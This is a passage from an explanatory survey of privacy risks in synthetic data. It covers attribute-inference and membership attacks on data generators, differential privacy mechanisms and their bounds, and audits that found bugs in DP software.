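### Turning synthetic counts into equations

Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, avoid the problem of choosing a baseline. Before generating the data, they replace the target's secret value with the result of a coin toss. Nothing else about the target can then predict the value, so anyone without the synthetic data guesses it correctly exactly 50% of the time. Any accuracy above 50% must come from the target's own record.

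The attacker has the synthetic table and, for everyone in the real table, knows every column except the secret one. Synthetic data must roughly match many of the real table's counts to be useful, and the attack relies on this.

Suppose the attacker knows the age and smoking habit of all eight patients from the earlier table and wants to know whether patient 4, the only non-smoker in their 60s, has heart disease. Write t₁ to t₈ for the secret values, where 1 means heart disease and 0 means none. The attacker reads the share with heart disease in each group from the synthetic data and multiplies it by the real size of the group:

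| Group | Share in the synthetic data | Real patients | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60s | 48% | 4 | t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ ≈ 1.92 |
| 30s | 2% | 3 | t₅ + t₆ + t₇ ≈ 0.06 |
| 90s | 0% | 1 | t₈ ≈ 0 |
| Smokers | 27% | 4 | t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₇ ≈ 1.08 |
| Non-smokers | 24% | 4 | t₄ + t₅ + t₆ + t₈ ≈ 0.96 |

Almost nobody in their 30s or 90s has heart disease, so t₅ to t₈ must be close to 0. The last equation then implies that t₄ is close to 1, so the attacker learns that patient 4 has heart disease without having to find a synthetic row that resembles patient 4.

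The equations don't agree perfectly, because synthetic shares are only approximate. By age there are 1.98 cases in total, and by smoking habit there are 2.04. The attacker therefore uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. It chooses values between 0 and 1 that make the total error as small as possible:

minimise Σⱼ |rⱼ − Σ tᵢ|, where the inner sum runs over the patients in group j

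Here rⱼ is the number on the right of equation j. In every solution with the smallest error, t₄ is between 0.84 and 0.96, which rounds to 1. The attack cannot separate patients 1, 2 and 3, because they belong to exactly the same groups. For this reason, Annamalai and colleagues attacked only people whose known values were unique in the table.

The full attack defines each group by two known columns instead of one. In the experiments, that gave about 5,000 equations for 1,000 unknown values.

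### Which generators and records were exposed

Annamalai and colleagues used census records, where the secret attribute was sex, and San Francisco fire department call records, where it was the type of unit sent. They ran 500 rounds per setting. In each round, they drew 1,000 real records, chose a random target whose known values were unique, and generated synthetic data.

The attack worked best against RAP, a generator that adjusts synthetic records until chosen counts match the real ones. These are its accuracies:

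| Synthetic records released | Census | Fire calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

At a million records, the attack beat two earlier ones by up to 9.6 points. One of those copied the value that gave the closest match to a synthetic record, and the other trained a classifier on the synthetic data. At 1,000 and 10,000 records, an earlier attack did better, so the middle row understates what an attacker could achieve with a synthetic table the size of the real one.

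The Bayesian network was also vulnerable, with an AUC above 0.75 at a million records. CTGAN and the generator that draws each column independently kept the attack's success at about 50% at every size, although both had exposed outliers to membership inference. Independent columns protect patient 4 from this attack because they remove the link between heart disease and everything the attacker knows. CTGAN's protection also came with a loss of accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error in its three-column census statistics was 0.35, compared with 0.01 for RAP.

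These results suggest that people who aren't outliers are also at risk. The targets were chosen at random from records with unique known values, and many people are unique in a table with enough columns. More columns also give the attacker more equations. On the fire data, raising the number of equations from 1,000 to 10,000 improved the attack's accuracy against RAP by more than 20 points.

But several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Annamalai and colleagues set RAP to match all the three-column counts, which the attack also uses, and they acknowledge that this made RAP especially vulnerable. They also generated a million synthetic records from 1,000 real ones, far more than most data holders would publish. The coin toss can give a target a value that doesn't fit the rest of the record, so some targets were more unusual than the real people they were based on.

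The attack's strongest assumption is that the attacker knows every column but one for everybody in the table. Few outsiders know that much about a hospital's patients. Annamalai and colleagues answer that agencies sometimes release the same data in several forms, and cite a US survey of household income that is available both as individual records and as synthetic data. The attack is a serious concern for data released in this way, but a much smaller one for a hospital that has released only synthetic data.

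They also conclude that no generator without differential privacy was both useful and safe, which they defined as errors below 0.20 and attack accuracy below 60%. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the Bayesian network exceeded the privacy limit by only 0.8 points when it released 1,000 records on the census data. With 500 rounds, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by about 2 points.

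### Whether population-level inference is a harm

In the smoking example, the synthetic data raised the attacker's accuracy from 60% to 88% without using the victim's record. Researchers disagree about whether this 28-point increase is a privacy harm.

One side regards such inferences as ordinary science. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) responds to a study that predicted North Carolina voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses using census data. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private data as with older data, which the researchers took as a sign that differential privacy might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues, who include Dwork and Roth, return to the example of smoking and cancer. They argue that the prediction, like the link between smoking and cancer, describes a relationship in the population,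 here between names, places and ethnicity, and that it changes if the person moves house. They write that calling such a prediction a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same point about measurement. A test that compares an attacker's beliefs before and after a release counts everything the attacker learns from it as a violation, including general findings, so a hospital could pass only by publishing nothing useful.

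Jayaraman and Evans disagree. They argue that population-level inference is harmless only if the attacker already knows the population well, and they tested what happens when the attacker doesn't. The attacker had to name the 100 Texas patients most likely to be Hispanic, and these are the numbers who were:

| Real records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With the classifier's parameters |
|---|---|---|
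| 5,000 | 62 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 50 |

About 28 would be Hispanic by chance, so the attacker's 50 records were no use alone, but adding the classifier's parameters doubled the number of correct guesses. Neither differentially private training nor removing the most vulnerable records prevented this. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, likewise argue that accurate inferences from other people's records can disclose private information about someone, and question the assumption that such inferences never violate privacy.

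Attribute inference also works better on some groups than on others. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) describes attacks on trained models that first find the groups where it works best and then target only those. The paper also says that attackers will rarely have records that closely match the private data, so a comparison with imputation may assume knowledge that attackers lack.

Both sides have a point because they answer different questions. Bun and colleagues are right that the 28 points don't measure how well the hospital protected anyone's record, since a smoker could not have avoided them by staying out of the data. But an insurer who refuses to cover a smoker because of a correct guess does the same damage whether the guess came from that smoker's record or from other people's. A data holder who wants to prevent this has to decide which relationships to publish, as well as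 how to protect each record.

That decision is harder for synthetic data than for a single research finding. A journal article reports a few chosen relationships, while a good synthetic table contains most of the relationships between its columns, including ones that nobody at the hospital has looked at. A classifier usually reveals fewer relationships, though it can reveal more than the one it was built to predict, as the warfarin model did.

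## What differential privacy adds and what it costs

Random sampling alone gives an ordinary generator a privacy guarantee that disappears once the synthetic table is as large as the real one. By adding noise while it builds the generator, a hospital can get a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many records it releases. The usual methods add noise to counts, training steps or votes.

### Noisy counts

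Many generators for tables work from marginals, which count the values in one column or in a few columns together. For the eight patients, the marginal for diagnosis is two cases of lung disease, two of heart disease, three fractures and one case of malaria. Adding or removing a patient changes one of these counts by 1. If the hospital adds random noise to every count, drawn from a peaked curve called the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, the noisy counts satisfy differential privacy with that ε and δ = 0.

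With ε = 1, the noisy malaria count is above 0.5 about 70% of the time if patient 8 is in the table and 30% of the time if not. An attacker who guesses from that count is right about 70% of the time, but would always be right with the exact count.

Generators differ in which marginals they measure. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, describe two of the best-known ones:

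- MST takes noisy counts of every column. It then links the columns into a tree by choosing closely related pairs, and takes noisy counts of each pair. A table with 15 columns needs 14 pairs.
- PrivBayes builds a Bayesian network, choosing for each column a set of "parent" columns that help to predict it. It allows fewer parents when ε is small, because noise would swamp very detailed counts.

A later method, AIM, chooses marginals one at a time by estimated importance, and these marginals can cover more than two columns. All these choices depend on the real data, so they need noise too. Each choice and each count uses up part of ε. If 20 marginals share a total ε of 1 equally, the noise on each count is 20 times as large as for one marginal alone.

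### Noisy training steps and votes

Neural networks usually get their guarantee from a training method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD):

1. Pick a small random batch of records. For each one, compute its gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would make the model fit that record better.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. Average the gradients, add Gaussian noise and update the parameters.
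4. Keep a running total of the privacy loss, and stop when it reaches the chosen ε.

Shortening the gradients limits how much an unusual record like patient 8's can change the model, and the noise hides the effect that remains. In a GAN, only the discriminator needs these two steps, because the generator never receives the real records. In a diffusion model, the denoising network needs them.

In PATE-GAN, the holder instead splits the real records into separate groups and trains one discriminator, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on whether each generated record looks real, and the holder adds noise to the vote totals. A student discriminator learns only from generated records labeled by these noisy votes, and the generator trains against the student. Patient 8 is in only one group, so their record can change only one teacher's vote, and the noise is large enough to hide that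 change.

Hafner and Sun describe DP-SGD as the main private training method for both predictive and generative networks. The voting method protected classifiers before anyone applied it to GANs. A classifier and a generator with the same ε and δ have the same formal limit on privacy loss, but the classifier may get better accuracy at that ε because it has fewer relationships to learn.

### What ε rules out

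The definition of differential privacy translates directly into a limit on membership attacks. If TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then TPR can't exceed either of these:

e^ε · FPR + δ

1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

This table shows what the limits mean when δ = 0. The last column assumes that one candidate in a hundred is a member.

| ε | Highest TPR at a 1% FPR | Highest share of accusations that are right |
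|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 1, differential privacy gives a strong guarantee that covers both patient 5 and patient 8, even against an attacker who has the generator's parameters and everyone else's records. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee is very weak, since it allows an attack that finds practically every member. Jebreel and colleagues consider an attack a real threat only if it is 95% reliable, and ruling out such an attack at this base rate would require an ε below about 7.5.

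This matters because large values are common. Researchers at SYNTHIA, the European health-data project, say they often use values of 5 to 10 to keep the results reasonably useful.

### One limit for several attacks

The limits in the table allow for the leakiest procedure that satisfies the definition, and most real procedures are less leaky. If a procedure only adds Gaussian noise, its limit is

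TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the largest effect one record can have, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 1.67. At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker can then find at most 25% of members. With ε = 1 and the same δ, the limit is 2.0%.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of limit to other attacks. The attacker knows every record except the target's and tries to write a description that fits only the target, guess one of the target's attributes, or reconstruct the whole record. Kulynych and colleagues prove that if the attacker would succeed with probability b without the release, the probability with the release is at most the highest TPR that any membership attack can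 reach at an FPR of b.

The proof treats each guess as a membership test. A guess that matches the target's record counts as a true positive if the hospital used that record and a false positive if it did not. The probability of a false positive is at most b, and differential privacy limits how far the probability of a true positive can be from the probability of a false positive.

For example, suppose patient 8 could have any of 100 diagnoses, all equally likely, so b is 1%. Gaussian noise limits the attacker's chance of naming malaria to 25% at ε = 8 and 2% at ε = 1. But if the attacker already gave malaria a 30% chance, the limit at ε = 8 would be 87%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a data holder could make a release look safe by assuming an unrealistically low b.

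Their method gives a much lower estimate of worst-case risk for the 2020 US census than older methods do. The state-level tables have an ε of 10.6, which by a standard calculation could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. A more careful older method gives 73 points, and theirs gives 52, which is still a large risk.

The more exact calculation also lets a developer meet the same limit with less noise. When Kulynych and colleagues trained a text classifier so that no attacker could gain more than 15 points, their method needed about 20% less noise, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. This improvement comes from better accounting and does not reduce privacy, at least by their measure of risk.

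### Errors in the software

All these limits hold only if the software does what the proof describes, and it often doesn't. Stadler and colleagues found that existing versions of PrivBayes and PATEGAN read facts such as each column's range directly from the real data, which can undo the protection completely. If the hospital's software builds its list of diagnoses from the table, malaria can appear in the synthetic data only if patient 8 is in the real data, however much noise the software adds to the counts.

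Auditors look for errors in differential privacy software by attacking it. They run the software thousands of times on two tables that differ in one record, and try to tell which table produced each output. If an attack on software meant to provide ε = 1 and δ = 0 found 60% of members at a 1% false positive rate, the true ε would have to be at least ln(60), or about 4.1. A real audit also allows for chance variation in the measured rates.

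*What do you want from theory alone?* applied this method to six versions of PrivBayes, MST and a private GAN. Four of them read ranges or categories from the real data. The audit also found a previously unknown error in a GAN entered in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. For MST with ε = 4, an auditor with the model's parameters measured a leak of 3.10, while one with only the synthetic data measured zero. A data holder who tests only the synthetic data could therefore easily miss a broken guarantee.

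PATE-GAN implementations had worse problems. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public versions, three of them from its original developers, and found 19 privacy violations. Two versions had no teacher models. In another, a bug gave every teacher the same group of records. All six leaked more than their stated ε of 1 allowed, even when the auditors had only synthetic data and attacked a real record from a medical dataset. The developers had fixed none of the errors by February 2025, eight months after the auditors reported them.

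More recently, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found 13 violations in 12 software libraries. Their tool runs a program on one table and records the noisy results. It then runs the program on a neighbouring table, feeds it the same noisy results, and checks whether anything else has changed. These are some of the errors:

- One version of PrivBayes added no noise at all under certain settings.
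- MOSTLY AI's software could spend ε twice on the same column and count it once.
- A program for training private classifiers read the list of possible labels from the real data.

The last error shows that classifiers have the same problem. Cebere and colleagues stopped testing each program at its first error, so the programs may contain others. They found no errors in the versions of MST and AIM from OpenDP, an open-source project.

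A correct program can leak almost as much as its privacy guarantee allows. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) built a table of ten identical records and added one that differed in every column. They trained 10,000 generators with and without it, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The attack, which used both the synthetic data and the noisy counts, measured a μ of at least 0.43, close to the theoretical limit of 0.45. The limit was therefore not overly cautious in this case, though few real tables would expose anyone so badly. The main test covered only noisy counts of single columns and left out the step that chooses marginals.

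They describe the library they tested, dpmm, as having no known violations. Two months earlier, however, Cebere and colleagues had reported that dpmm's version of AIM reads the possible values from the real data if the user doesn't supply them. Both results can be right if the auditors supplied the values. A hospital that uses such software should also supply them, from a public source such as a standard list of diagnoses.

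### Attacks on generators built from marginals

Ordinary tables are much harder to attack than an auditor's worst case. Golob and colleagues developed an attack called MAMA-MIA. To find which marginals the generator probably measured, the attacker runs the generator's selection step 50 times on similar real data and notes which marginals it picks. For each of these, the attacker computes the same kind of ratio as in DOMIAS, and a high weighted average suggests that the target record was in the training data.

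With 1,000 training records and ε = 10, the attack's AUC was 0.61 against MST and 0.58 against PrivBayes. The attack on MST took 14 minutes of computing. A shadow-model attack took almost two days and did slightly worse.

*TAMIS* makes the attack cheaper by working out the marginals from the synthetic data itself. Against MST, it recovered the whole tree correctly every time, without knowing the generator's settings. The experiments used 10,000 training records, and each was repeated on 50 samples. At ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, no attack had significant success against either generator. These are TAMIS's AUCs at higher values:

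| ε | MST, individuals | MST, households | PrivBayes, individuals | PrivBayes, households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

None of these attacks exceeded the formal limit, and the generators leaked far less in these tests than it permits. At ε = 10, the basic limit allows an attack that is right more than 99.99% of the time. Even if all of MST's noise were Gaussian, the tighter limit would allow an AUC of roughly 0.85 for an individual.

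MST's scores hardly changed between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000, where there is almost no noise left. MST measures only single columns and pairs of columns, so it probably doesn't capture most of what makes a person's record unusual. This protects people, but the protection comes from the generator's simplicity and isn't guaranteed. MAMA-MIA reached 0.79 on individuals against PrivBayes at ε = 1,000, where PrivBayes can use more detailed marginals.

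Households were easier to identify because each had at least five members, and either all or none of them were in the training data. The differential privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. For five records together, ε is effectively five times as large, so the limit for a five-person household at ε = 1 is the same as for an individual at ε = 5. A hospital with several rows per patient therefore has to set ε for each patient rather than each row.

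Golob and colleagues also won a contest on the same task. At ε = 1, they scored 0.61 against MST and 0.65 against PrivBayes, where guessing would score 0.5. These results seem to conflict with *TAMIS*, but each contest score came from only 100 households, so much of the difference may be luck.

### GANs and diffusion models with the same guarantee

Two generators with the same ε can still leak different amounts. In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) trained GANs and diffusion models on handwritten digits with DP-SGD, then attacked them using 20 shadow models. They trained one GAN on a fixed schedule and another on a schedule that adapted to the discriminator's performance. The table gives the AUC of each attack, with the image error (FID, lower is better) in brackets.

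| ε | GAN, fixed schedule | GAN, adaptive schedule | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0.74 (5.1) | – | 0.75 (3.1) |
| 10 | 0.53 (39.7) | 0.51 (18.6) | 0.60 (14.1) |
| 5 | 0.50 (101.8) | 0.49 (34.1) | 0.55 (30.2) |
| 1 | 0.49 (183.2) | 0.48 (73.2) | 0.52 (72.9) |

The diffusion model leaked more than the GANs at every ε. Poor image quality doesn't fully explain the GANs' advantage, since the adaptive GAN's images were nearly as good as the diffusion model's at ε = 5 and ε = 1. Sebag and colleagues attribute the gap to the diffusion model's training objective, which gives great weight to images with little noise and so makes the model more sensitive to each record.

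The evidence for this explanation is limited. Sebag and colleagues prove a higher upper limit on leakage for diffusion models, but a model with a higher limit doesn't necessarily leak more. They attacked the GANs using the discriminator's score and the diffusion model using a likelihood-ratio attack on denoising error, so part of the gap may reflect a stronger attack. The experiments covered only one simple image collection, and at ε = 1 the difference was small.

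### The cost in accuracy

Noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients, 375 of them with fractures and one with malaria, publishes a noisy count of each diagnosis with ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is less than half a percent of the fracture count but larger than the malaria count. If 20 marginals share the same ε, the standard deviation rises to about 28. The fracture count is still usable, but the standard deviation is now larger than the count for a group of 20 patients.

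No method can avoid this loss of accuracy for a single case like patient 8's, but for larger groups the loss shrinks as the data grows. The noise depends on ε and the number of marginals, not on the number of patients, so a hospital with 300 malaria patients could publish a fairly accurate count under the same guarantee.

Ganev and colleagues' study of PATE-GAN shows how differential privacy can affect a practical task. One of their datasets contains card transactions, of which only 0.17% have the positive label. They trained classifiers on synthetic data generated with ε = 1 and tested them on real data. For four of the six PATE-GAN versions, the classifiers had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52, so they had learned almost nothing about the rare class. The other two versions gave AUCs of 0.63 and 0.74, compared with the 0.87 reported in the original PATE-GAN paper.

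Matching the published result required giving the generator the exact share of positive records in the training data, which the privacy accounting had left out. The reported accuracy therefore seems to have depended on information leaked from the training data. The loss in performance was smaller on a dataset about epileptic seizures, where 20% of records are positive. Classifiers trained on real data had an average AUC of 0.81, and those trained on synthetic data had between 0.62 and 0.74.

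Even these figures may be too favourable. Ganev and colleagues took the best result from 25 synthetic datasets for each classifier, and all six programs leaked more than ε = 1 allows. A correct program would probably need to add more noise, which might make its data even less useful.
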